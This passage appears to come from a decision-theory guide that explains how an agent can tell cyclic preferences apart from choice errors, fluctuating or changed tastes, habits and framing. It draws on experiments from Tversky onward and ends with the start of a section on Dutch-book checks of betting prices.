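Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer a general method that takes no position on which differences are rational. For each option, the agent groups the menus that contain it, putting two menus together if taking the option from either is the same in every respect the agent cares about. Each pairing of an option with one of its groups then counts as one option in the graph.

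The test is the ordinary one if all menus go into a single group, and no choices can fail it if every menu gets its own group. The useful groupings are in between. The guest at the party would use two groups for apples, one for trays with a single apple and one for trays with more. His original choices no longer conflict. But if he took an apple from a tray with two apples and some pears, and a pear from a tray with three apples and some pears, his choices would form a loop again, because manners give him no reason to distinguish those trays.

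The groups should depend on the features of the choice, not on how good or bad the agent thinks it is. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a hostess who lovingly grew the apples on her tray but bought the pears in a shop. Taking one of her many pears might be exactly as rude as taking the last pear from another tray. They still count these as different options because the guest breaks a different norm each time.

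Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura proposed a simpler way to handle social norms, by deleting the forbidden options from each menu before looking for inconsistencies. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango at a party. An agent that had deleted the mango from the menu could not record that choice.

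### Counting orderings

Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) for another response to these examples, which is to let the chooser have more than one ranking. A set of rankings accounts for a record if, for every choice, at least one of the rankings puts the chosen option above everything else on offer. The measure of inconsistency is the smallest number of rankings that can account for the record, which is one if the record fits an ordinary ranking.

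The job candidate's cycle needs two orderings. A ≻ B ≻ C accounts for choosing A over B and B over C, and C ≻ B ≻ A accounts for choosing C over A. Two orderings are enough for any record of choices between pairs, provided the agent never reverses its choice between the same two options, because for every pair, either a given ordering or its exact reverse ranks the chosen option higher. Even an agent that tossed a coin for each of the 45 pairs among ten options would never need more than two, so on such records the number of orderings can't distinguish a single cycle from random choices.

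Longer menus make the count of orderings more informative. Suppose a diner takes soup from a menu of soup, salad and pasta, takes salad when the canteen adds curry, and takes pasta when it adds a sandwich instead. Soup, salad and pasta are on all three menus, so no ordering can account for more than one of these choices, and explaining the record takes three orderings. Explaining the choices of the diner with the steak takes two, one for good restaurants and one for poor ones.

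The method doesn't explain why a particular ordering applied on a particular day. The restaurant customer can explain it, because the menu shows which restaurant they are in. The candidate could claim to have ranked the contracts by prestige at two of the offers and by salary at the other, but would still be $60 poorer. A second ordering explains a loop only if the agent can say in advance when it will apply.

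### Logging the context

The canteen record from earlier contained the loop soup → salad → pasta → soup. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a consumer who chooses cold salad in hot weather and hot soup in cold weather, and the diner's choices might also depend on the weather. Suppose it was cold on Monday, when they took soup over salad, and hot on Thursday, when they took pasta over soup. If the weather changes only how much they like soup, the loop becomes the chain soup on a cold day → salad → pasta → soup on a hot day.

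The diner can only find this out if the log has a column for the weather. More generally, an agent that wants to use any of these methods needs to store:

- the full menu, including how many of each item there were and what would happen to the items it left
- what it believed about each option, and whether the menu had changed that belief
- conditions outside the menu, such as the weather or who was watching
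- the wording in which someone presented the options
- its reason for the choice, written down at the time.

The last item protects the agent from itself. Once it has found a loop, it can make the loop disappear by claiming to care about any difference between the entries, so a reason it wrote down beforehand is better evidence than one it thinks of afterwards. (An agent might also sincerely enjoy swapping things, or have changed its tastes between entries, and either would need evidence of its own.)

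A reason can also be tested against later choices. If the weather explains the diner's loop, they should choose soup over pasta on the next cold day, because they prefer soup to salad on cold days and salad to pasta in any weather. If they choose pasta again, their preferences form a loop even on cold days, so the weather doesn't explain it.

The log should include the wording of each option because different descriptions of the same option can lead to different choices, an effect called framing. Suppose the diner takes a yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free" over an apple, and a week later takes an apple over the same yoghurt labelled "5% fat". The diner could remove the loop by treating the differently labelled yoghurts as two options. But if they look at the two pots side by side, they will probably see that the contents are the same and have no preference between them. The label is then irrelevant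 by their own standards, so they should count the yoghurts as one option and accept that their choices were inconsistent. They don't need a general theory of rational preference to conclude this.

A diner who insists that the label matters can ask whether they would pay a cent to swap one pot for the other. If they wouldn't, they probably have no strict preference between the pots. The visitor choosing a dessert, by contrast, might well pay a cent to avoid leaving a friend with the small apple.

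## Telling a cycle from random error

Even if an agent has named every option in its log correctly, choice errors can produce a cycle that isn't in its preferences. A choice error is a choice that departs from the agent's preference at that moment. For example, the agent may have misread an offer, forgotten one of the options or pressed the wrong button.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and gets any choice between two of them wrong 10% of the time, independently of its other choices. In one round it makes all three choices. It can produce a loop in two ways:

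- It chooses correctly between A and B and between B and C, but mistakenly takes C over A. The probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.
- It mistakenly takes B over A and C over B, but correctly takes A over C, which gives a loop in the other direction. The probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009.

If an agent ranks A, B and C consistently but errs on 10% of its choices, 9% of its rounds look cyclic. If an agent really has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and errs at the same rate, it shows that cycle when it makes no errors (0.9³ = 0.729) and the reverse cycle when it makes three (0.1³ = 0.001). So 73% of its rounds look cyclic, and the other 27% look like an ordinary ranking.

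### Repeating the choices

The agent can separate the two cases by facing each pair several times and looking for a loop among its majority choices.

| Times each pair came up | Chance of a loop from an ordinary ranking | Chance of a loop from a real cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 97% |

The agent can also use repeated choices to estimate how often it makes errors. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) uses a "true and error" model, in which a person's preferences stay fixed during a block of choices but their answers are subject to random error. If someone errs on a choice with probability e, they give different answers on two occasions with probability 2e(1 − e), because they can err the first time only or the second time only. Someone who reverses 18% of the time therefore has an error rate of 10%. The agent can calculate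 this rate without knowing which answer was the mistake or assuming that its preferences are transitive.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. If the job candidate once wrote down the wrong salary for contract C and consults that note at every offer, the mistake recurs every time. If an agent makes each comparison once, with a 10% chance of error, and copies its answer from then on, it learns no more from twenty rounds than from one, and errors still have a 9% chance of making an ordinary ranking look like a loop. The reversal method would also estimate the agent's error rate as zero, because the agent never contradicts itself. Repetition helps only if the agent evaluates the options afresh instead of looking up what it chose before.

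Errors that occur together within a round can reverse an agent's ranking without creating a cycle. For example, if an agent that ranks A first, B second and C third reads a list upside down and gets all three choices wrong, it takes B over A, C over B and C over A.

The number of loops in a log is a poor measure of how inconsistent an agent is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who compares options numbered 0 to 101 and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If the exception is 0 over 2, there is one loop of three options. If it is 0 over 101, there are 100 such loops, one through each number in between. A single misread offer could likewise create many loops in an agent's log.

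### Tastes that fluctuate

An agent can also leave a loop without making any errors, if its tastes fluctuate. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a student called Jim repeatedly offers his dissertation advisor a choice of two meeting places. Out of 30 offers for each pair, she chooses the alumni center (A) over the business library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Her majority choices form a loop, but she has simply been choosing the place closest to where she teaches that day:

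| Day | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

Each day's ranking is ordinary. A is above B on Monday and Friday, B is above C on Monday and Wednesday, and C is above A on Wednesday and Friday. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in 1785 for majority votes, with voters in place of days. More repetition would make Jim more confident in the wrong conclusion, because her majority choices really do form a cycle.

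The size of the majorities can help. Consider the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". At most two can be true of any strict ranking, since all three together would be a cycle. However the advisor's rankings vary from day to day, the average number of true statements therefore can't exceed two. That average is also the sum of the three probabilities, so

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

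This is a form of the triangle inequality, and the same limit applies to the loop in the other direction. The advisor's total is ⅔ + ⅔ + ⅔ = 2, exactly at the limit. The agent with a real cycle and a 10% error rate has a total of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, which no mixture of ordinary rankings could produce. The agent with an ordinary ranking and the same error rate has a total of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9.

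### What the limit can miss

Regenwetter and colleagues compare Jim's advisor with another student's advisor, who takes A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time. His majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but his total is 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. They conclude that only the second advisor's rationality is open to question. Their model allows for changing tastes but not for errors. Someone who always ranked the places A, B, C, but erred 10% of the time on the first two comparisons and 30% of the time on the third, would produce the same numbers. If the error rate e were the same for every pair, a single ranking could not exceed the limit, because its total would be 2 − e. An agent that finds a total slightly above 2 should therefore estimate its error rate for each pair before concluding that it has a cycle.

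A total below 2 doesn't rule out cycles either. Birnbaum gives an example in which all 100 of someone's rounds are cyclic, 66 in one direction and 34 in the other. The probabilities are 0.66 each and add up to 1.98. Someone who, like the advisor, switches between three ordinary rankings would have almost the same probabilities. An agent that has reduced its log to percentages for each pair can't tell these two histories apart.

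Birnbaum solves this by keeping the three choices of each round together. If Jim offered his advisor all three pairs on the same Monday, she would choose A over B, B over C and A over C. Three such questions have eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cyclic. The true-and-error model estimates how often each pattern was the person's real preference, along with an error rate for each question.

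Birnbaum uses a made-up record of 200 rounds to show what this adds. The three probabilities add up to 1.8, well within the limit, but 71 of the rounds contain the same loop. The model fits best if the person's true preferences formed a cycle in 66% of the rounds and the ranking A, C, B in the other 34%, with error rates of about 20%. He found no mixture of ordinary rankings that fitted acceptably, even allowing for errors.

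This method assumes that tastes stay the same throughout a round. If the advisor's location changed at random before every choice, some of her rounds would contain loops too, but a given loop could appear in at most (⅔)³, or about 30%, of them. A much higher proportion over many rounds would be evidence against such random changes.

### Experiments on people

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce cycles. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each gamble from b to e raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so e offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble was shown on a card, with the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore a small difference in the chances and take the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large.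 They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

He tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose first choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they faced each of the ten pairs 20 times, mixed with other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

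Tversky tested the students for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who takes A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time also takes A over C at least half the time. Six of the eight violated it, and five of those violations were statistically significant. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a mistake in his statistical test, and with their own test only one violation was significant. But Jim's advisor also violates weak stochastic transitivity, so even a correct test of it can't distinguish a cycle from fluctuating tastes.

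Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the same data using the limit of 2. The student described above chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and e over a 85%, for a total of 2.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, someone whose true probabilities were within the limit could easily have produced these results. Six of the eight students exceeded the limit, but only one did so clearly enough to rule out chance, and another was borderline.

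They then ran a new experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, this time without selecting people who seemed likely to have cycles. Each student made 818 choices, covering an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Only two of the 54 resulting records (18 students and three sets of gambles) exceeded the limit significantly, about as many as one would expect by chance with a 5% false-alarm rate. Both came from the same student. In simulations of randomly chosen violations, the test detected 77%, so it probably wouldn't have missed large violations in most of the students.

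The same experiment shows that a count of loops can be misleading. The two records that failed the test contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while those that passed contained between 0 and 55. Someone who can hardly tell the gambles apart and chooses at random would produce a loop in a quarter of all rounds, but the expected total of their three probabilities would be only 1.5.

### How common are real cycles?

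Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of cyclic preferences. Birnbaum mostly agrees, but for different reasons. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) gave people versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times as large. In one condition, 327 people made each choice twice, so the researchers could estimate their error rate. After allowing for errors, the researchers estimated that about 1% had a real cycle among the three gambles they analysed.

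Birnbaum also found evidence against an assumption behind Regenwetter and colleagues' statistics, that each choice is an independent draw from an unchanging mixture of rankings. For 15 of their 18 students, choices differed more between rounds further apart, as if the students' tastes or understanding had drifted during the experiment. One student who passed their test showed the same loop of four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. Independent draws from ordinary rankings would have had less than a 1% chance of producing that loop in 12 or more rounds. Birnbaum doesn't conclude that the cycle is real, because four gambles can be picked from five in five ways, and one of those sets could have looked unusual by luck.

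More recent work finds cycles in a larger minority. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications. They compared models in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, which can produce cycles, with models that can't. The sample was 116 people, 26 of whom had taken only a pretest. Models with majority loops fitted best for almost 30% of the sample by one statistical method and had strong support for 35% by another. Violations of the stricter limit of 2 were less common, at 15.5% and 23.3% respectively. They also corrected the 1985 verdict on Tversky's students, finding that three of the eight significantly broke weak stochastic transitivity.

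Ranyard and colleagues also tested whether they could use one set of a person's choices to predict whether another set would contain majority loops. A model with such loops fitted best for 19 of the 29 people predicted to have them, compared with 4 of 31 others. Independent random errors wouldn't make loops recur in the same people like this, but fluctuating tastes could. If Jim's advisor kept the same timetable next term, her majority choices would form the same loop again. The violations of the limit of 2 are therefore better evidence of real cycles, though they still come from percentages for each pair, which Birnbaum considers inadequate.

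*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses different evidence, the time people take to choose. People tend to choose more slowly and make more errors when two options are close in value, so if errors cause most loops, most loops should include at least one slow choice. In two existing datasets, however, 54% and 90% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity involved only choices that were fast for that person.

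Speed alone doesn't rule out changing tastes, since Jim's advisor could choose instantly every day. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore developed a stricter test that combines choice frequencies with response times. They report that a substantial share of the violations pass it, and argue that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain them, even if the preferences vary. This argument depends on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger, so an agent would need to know that the same is true of its own choices before using the test on itself.

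Results from other kinds of choice are also mixed. *Intransitive Preferences or Choice Errors*, a reply to Birnbaum, defends a 2018 experiment by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, who based their gambles on sets of dice in which each die tends to beat the next and the last tends to beat the first. It reports that Birnbaum's reanalysis, which allowed for errors, largely agreed with their evidence of cycles. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports that the choices of all 28 people in a test of moral preferences were compatible with a single transitive ranking and some noise. But a version of that model with tighter limits on the error rate performed poorly, so the result depends on how much error one accepts.

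Some of these estimates measure majority loops, others measure totals above 2, and others measure loops that persist after correcting for errors. In many of the experiments, researchers also used gambles designed to produce cycles, and in some they selected the people most likely to show them. None of the figures is an estimate of how often people have cycles in everyday life.

The disagreement still affects how much evidence an agent needs. With a 10% error rate, a cyclic round is about eight times as likely from an agent with a real cycle as from one with an ordinary ranking. If 1% of agents have a cycle and the rest have an ordinary ranking, one cyclic round raises the probability of a real cycle to only about 8%, and three in a row raise it to 84%. If a quarter of agents have a cycle, a single cyclic round raises it to 73%.

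### Different causes, different remedies

An agent with fluctuating tastes can lose money just as one with cyclic preferences can. Suppose Jim's advisor has booked the alumni center for a meeting at the end of term, and can change the booking for $1 each time. If her ranking of the places depends on where she is when she chooses, she pays to switch to the library on Wednesday, to the coffee shop on Friday, and back to the alumni center the following Monday. She has paid $3 to end up with her original booking, although her ranking contained no cycle on any of those days.

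The diagnosis therefore matters more for how the agent can stop losing money than for whether it has already lost some. The advisor can keep all three rankings and use the one for the day of the meeting. An agent that makes random errors can consider each swap three times and follow the majority, which would cut a 10% error rate to 2.8%. Neither remedy would be enough for an agent with a real cycle. It has no consistent ranking to consult, and rechecking would usually confirm that it wants each swap, so it would have to change a preference or adopt a rule against completing the loop.

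## Telling a cycle from changed tastes

A single loop of trades doesn't show that an agent's preferences were cyclic, because the agent may have changed its mind between trades. The job candidate took contract C over A, then B over C, then A over B. If they ranked the contracts B, C, A during the first two trades and came to prefer A to B before the third, they had a consistent ranking at every moment. A change of taste is a lasting switch from one set of preferences to another, unlike the momentary fluctuations of the advisor who chose the nearest meeting place. Each time the loop repeats, a change of taste becomes a less believable explanation.

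### Counting the changes

Suppose the candidate keeps accepting the dean's offers. Any two consecutive trades fit an ordinary ranking, but any three contain the whole cycle, so a period of stable taste can cover at most two consecutive trades. Explaining one lap by changed tastes therefore requires at least two periods, with one change between them. Explaining four laps, or twelve trades, requires at least six periods and five changes.

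| Laps | Trades | Paid | Fewest changes of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $60 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | $120 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | $240 | 5 |
| 10 | 30 | $600 | 14 |

If the candidate's tastes changed only five times in four laps, each period between changes covers exactly two trades, which are enough to determine the ranking in that period. From best to worst, the ranking is B, C, A for the first two trades, C, A, B for the next two, and A, B, C for the two after that, and then the sequence repeats. At every change, the contract the candidate has just obtained drops from first place to last. Someone's tastes could change like this, but the dean would need remarkable luck for his offers to match the changes.

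Longer loops are easier to explain as changes in taste. In a loop of ten options, a single ranking can explain any nine consecutive trades. One change of ranking is therefore enough to explain twelve trades, and nine changes are enough to explain nine full trips around the loop.

The two rankings that account for one lap also account for all twelve trades, but to match the order of the trades, the candidate would have to switch between them seven times.

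### Finding the fewest break points

The same count works for any dated record. The agent reads from the beginning and extends the first stretch until the next choice would close a loop. It puts a break before that choice, starts a new stretch there and repeats the process. This gives the fewest possible breaks. Removing choices from a consistent stretch can't create a loop, so ending a stretch early never lets later stretches extend further into the record. For purchases, the agent checks each stretch against GARP instead.

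In the canteen record, the diner chose soup over salad on Monday, salad over pasta on Tuesday and pasta over soup on Thursday. If the diner reads the record forwards, the first conflict appears on Thursday, which suggests that their tastes changed just before then. If they read it backwards from Friday, every choice fits one ranking until Monday's, which suggests a change just after Monday. One change is enough to explain the week, and it could have happened at any time between Monday's lunch and Thursday's.

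An older measure of inconsistency counts deletions instead of breaks. Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, describe it as the smallest number of choices one must remove to make the rest consistent, and credit it to Houtman and Maks. The two counts respond differently to errors and taste changes. Suppose three agents each face the same three pairs in rotation, making 99 choices in all:

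| What happened | Fewest breaks | Fewest deletions |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ranking, with one slip in the middle | 2 | 1 |
| An ordinary ranking that reversed completely after 48 choices | 1 | 48 |
| A real cycle | 49 | 33 |

A slip can be explained by deleting a few choices from the record, and a lasting change in tastes by breaking the record at a few points. A cycle that the agent keeps repeating takes many deletions or many breaks. The fewest breaks are easier to find than the fewest deletions, because finding the fewest deletions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to stay practical as the record grows.

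Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, looked for a break of this kind in data from a fantasy market that Yahoo and O'Reilly Media ran in 2005. Players traded shares in technologies, guided by how many people were searching for each one. Aprem and Krishnamurthy used the search scores in place of prices and the average share prices in place of quantities. The data for WiFi and WiMAX, two competing wireless technologies, were consistent from April 1 to April 17, but not from April 1 to April 29. A model with one change, in which WiMAX became more attractive on April 18, fitted the whole period. That date matched Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip.

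The outside event makes the break more credible, since the method found the date from the trading data alone. But the players had learned something about WiMAX's prospects, and the test can't distinguish a change in their beliefs from a change in their tastes.

### Limiting the size of the changes

An agent that allows itself a new taste at every purchase can explain almost anything. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, show that this is true even if its taste for only one good can change. In their model, the consumer's utility at time t is

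v(q) + αₜq₁,

where v(q) is a fixed utility function of everything bought, q₁ is the quantity of the one good, and αₜ is the consumer's extra liking for it at that time. If the consumer never buys exactly the same quantity of that good twice, some series of values for αₜ makes the whole record consistent.

The proof treats a change in taste as a change in price. A shopper who values rice $1 a kilo less behaves as if rice cost $1 more. If these "virtual prices" are high enough, a bundle with less rice always costs less than one with more. Every arrow in the graph then runs from a purchase with more rice to one with less, so the arrows can't form a loop.

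A small change in tastes could explain the choices of the shopper who bought rice and beans on two days. On the first day, rice cost $1 a kilo, and the second day's bundle would have cost less than the one the shopper bought. If rice was worth slightly over $1 a kilo less to them that day, its virtual price was just over $2. At that price, the second day's bundle would have cost more than the one they bought, so the two choices would no longer conflict.

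Some pattern of tastes nearly always fits, so Adams and colleagues look for the smallest one by minimising the sum of the squared values of αₜ. They applied the method to British spending on tobacco between 1980 and 2000, when tobacco's relative price rose. The survey interviewed different households each year, so they couldn't follow individuals. Instead they took people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, divided them by whether they had stayed in school past the minimum leaving age, and followed light, moderate and heavy smokers in each group. They defined each kind of smoker by a fixed position in the group's distribution of tobacco spending, assuming that people kept their places in it.

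The price rise alone could not account for the fall in smoking in any group. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes moved further away from tobacco in the more educated group. Among heavy smokers, the difference between the education groups wasn't statistically significant. These are minimum changes, so the real ones may have been larger. They also depend on the assumption about people keeping their places, which the researchers call "strong but not incredible".

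### Habits

Some changes of taste result from the agent's earlier choices. The economist Paul Samuelson remarked in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday could affect his choice between wine and milk today. A person like this may have one fixed utility function that covers both past and present consumption.

*Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009) shows how to test for such a function without assuming its exact form. The test splits the price of a habit-forming good into what the household would pay to consume it now and the value of its effect on later enjoyment. For a harmful habit, the second part is negative. The household passes if some combination of these hidden values and a discount rate makes its whole record consistent.

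He used a survey of Spanish households that recorded spending on 14 categories of goods for up to eight quarters, and tested each of the 2,388 households that bought tobacco separately. For comparison he also ran GARP and a test of the life-cycle model, in which a household with stable tastes and perfect foresight plans its spending across all periods. The table sets the pass rates beside those of simulated households that chose at random:

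| Test | Real households passing | Random choices passing | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Life-cycle model | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| One-quarter habits in all goods | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

The last column shows a measure that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 for comparing models that differ in how much behavior they allow. By this measure, the one-quarter tobacco habit model does no better than chance, although five times as many households passed its test as passed the life-cycle test. The two-quarter model does best, but four in five random choosers would also pass its test.

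A household with a consistent habit can fail GARP, so an agent that finds a loop in its purchases should check whether its earlier consumption explains the loop. Even if it does, the cause may not be habit. Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, prove that no finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can distinguish habit from anticipation, where expected future consumption affects what a person enjoys now.

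An agent that likes variety could also go round the dean's loop indefinitely, if it always prefers whichever contract it has gone longest without. The break count would keep rising, though the agent has followed one rule throughout. The agent can test for this by reversing the order of the offers. Suppose it holds A and is offered B, then C, then A. If it likes variety, it will accept each offer, but if it has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, it will refuse B.

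### The case for stable tastes

Some economists prefer not to explain choices by changes in taste. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker write that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They attribute apparent changes in taste to prices, incomes, and accumulated knowledge and experience. On this view, someone who listens to more music every year has the same tastes as before, but has become better at enjoying music.

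A critical essay with the same title, Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objects that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say their tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker can accept that people talk this way and still propose looking for explanations in changed circumstances rather than changed tastes. This helps an agent reading its own log, because it can check whether the candidate's rent went up between the second trade and the third much more easily than it can check "I felt differently by then."

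The advantage disappears if the supposed cause is also unobservable. An unrecorded stock of musical experience, for example, can explain as much as an unrecorded change of taste. In 1980 the economists Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer pointed out that the distinction between preferences and constraints matters little in such cases.

The opposite mistake is to infer a change of taste whenever a model of stable tastes fails. Chalfant and Alston examined the belief that health worries had turned consumers against red meat. They warned that if researchers assume the wrong form for the demand equations, the error can look like a change of taste. They therefore used revealed-preference tests, which don't need those equations. No method avoids assumptions altogether, and *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) acknowledges that each of its tests for stable preferences also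 tests other assumptions.

### Causes of a change

The fall in smoking could be an example of learning a fact. Adams and colleagues cite surveys showing that far more people believed smoking caused heart disease in 1996 than in 1984. By 1996, 83.3% of the more educated and 72.4% of the less educated believed it. They leave a formal test of the connection to later work. If the connection is real, many of those who quit had wanted to avoid heart disease all along. An agent can test this explanation by asking whether it would have chosen differently earlier had it known the fact. Facts are also a poor excuse for going round a loop many times, because each return needs fresh information. (Changing beliefs cause further problems when an agent bets on them.)

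Acquiring a taste is different from learning new information. Someone who dislikes olives at twenty and loves them at thirty may have known every relevant fact at twenty except what it would be like to enjoy them. Their preference changed because they ate olives for ten years, and no information would have changed their choice at twenty.

Some reversals are predictable. Suppose an agent values a sum of money at its amount divided by (1 + 0.2 × the number of days until it arrives). Today it prefers $110 in 31 days, which it values at $15.28, to $100 in 30 days, which it values at $14.29. On day 30, it prefers $100 immediately to $110 the next day, which it then values at $91.67. If it starts with the $100 prize, it will pay 50 cents today to exchange it for the later prize and another 50 cents on day 30 to change back. It ends with its original prize and $1 less. Splitting the log once, between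 the two exchanges, makes the choices in each part consistent, but the agent applied the same formula throughout.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, describes two remedies for an agent that foresees such a reversal. The first is precommitment, in which the agent restricts its later choices, for example by making the first exchange irrevocable. The second is consistent planning, in which the agent rejects any plan it won't follow through, so it would decline the first exchange knowing that it would later undo it. The reversal doesn't arise if the agent discounts by the same percentage for each day of delay, because its preference between the two prizes then stays the same as they get closer.

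Planning of this kind requires an accurate forecast of future tastes. *HorizonBench* (2026) describes evidence that people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones, an error economists call projection bias. An agent that logs its forecasts can check whether it makes the same mistake.

The party who profits from a change in tastes can also cause it. Suppose that before each offer, the dean arranges a lunch with someone who raves about the contract he is about to propose. The candidate's ranking shifts every time, and the dean collects $60 each time around the loop, even though the candidate's preferences are consistent at every moment. The break count could be as high as for a real cycle, so the candidate would need other evidence, such as whether the changes always come just after a lunch. They could also deal with someone who makes the same offers without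 the lunches, and if the loop continues, the dean's persuasion wasn't the cause.

### Which changes an agent can accept

Deliberate influence isn't always a reason to reject a change in tastes. Adams and colleagues compare anti-smoking campaigns to a tax, since both reduce smoking, and plenty of former smokers are grateful for the campaigns. But the agent can't decide whether to accept a change just by asking itself whether it approves, because it will judge by its new tastes, and its old tastes are no more neutral.

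Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. The older man would call his change of heart maturity, while his younger self would call it corruption, even if both knew exactly how it came about.

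In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values change should decide by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose the candidate gives each contract three points for first place, two for second and one for third. If the three rankings (B, C, A; C, A, B; and A, B, C) have equal weight, each contract averages two points, so the candidate is indifferent between them and won't pay $20 for any swap. This protection depends on the weights staying fixed. If the candidate always gives extra weight to the current ranking, the average changes with it and they may cycle through the contracts again. The method also needs a common scale for comparing how much different selves care.

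An agent can avoid some of these difficulties by examining how its preference changed instead of what it changed to. It can ask whether it would keep the new preference if it fully understood the cause. If the candidate learns that the lunches were arranged and loses interest in contract C, they have good reason to disown the change. A former smoker who learns who paid for the health campaign probably won't start smoking again. This test wouldn't help the nobleman, who already knows the cause and rejects the change anyway, but it gives an agent a way to discount preferences that a dealer has created.

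### Losses that span a change

Money-pump arguments assume that preferences stay the same during the trades, so a loss that spans a real change in preferences isn't evidence of a cycle. Suppose someone sells a piano to a dealer for $900, takes up music again two years later and buys it back for $1,000. They have the same piano and $100 less, as they would after a money pump. But the dealer would have made the same $100 if a neighbour had bought the piano, and nobody would then suspect either customer of inconsistency.

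The owner may have planned badly if they had strong reason to expect to play again and could have stored the piano for less than $100. If they had no reason to expect that, they were only unlucky.

The candidate who has completed the cycle four times can't as easily blame bad luck. If their tastes rotate after every second trade, they have seen the whole sequence by the end of the second lap and can predict the next change. A consistent planner would then stop paying for swaps it expected to reverse, unless it got at least $20 worth of use out of each contract before trading it away.

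## Finding a sure loss in recorded betting prices

The job candidate knew what each contract offered, but the value of a bet also depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to pay out. If an agent's probabilities are inconsistent with each other, it can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, even if its preferences contain no cycle. This set is called a sure-loss book, or more commonly a Dutch book.

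A ticket on an event pays a fixed stake if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. An agent's betting price for an event is the price at which it would either buy or sell a ticket with a stake of 1. If the agent thinks rain is 30% likely, its betting price for rain is 0.30. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti called betting prices coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

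Suppose two horses are running in the same race. Let h be a win for the first horse and k a win for the second. The agent pays 0.40 for a ticket on h and 0.35 for one on k, and sells someone a ticket on "h or k" for 0.60. The table gives its gain or loss on each bet:

| Winner | Bought h at 0.40 | Bought k at 0.35 | Sold "h or k" at 0.60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First horse | +0.60 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
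| Second horse | −0.40 | +0.65 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Another horse | −0.40 | −0.35 | +0.60 | −0.15 |

Together, the two tickets the agent bought pay out exactly when the one it sold does, so the payoffs cancel. The agent paid 0.75 for the two tickets and received 0.60 for the one, so it loses 0.15 whatever happens. A search for closed loops of trades wouldn't find this loss, because the agent never got back a ticket it had traded away.

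The agent broke the rule that the probability of either of two mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. The other two basic rules of probability are that no probability is negative and that a certain event has probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a set of bets that guarantees a loss for an agent whose prices break any of these rules. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

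### The general check

A record may contain prices for dozens of events with complicated connections between them. To check the record, the agent first lists the possible worlds, meaning every combination of outcomes that could occur. It works out what each bet would gain or lose in each world, as in the table, and then looks for stakes at which the bets combined would lose money in every world.

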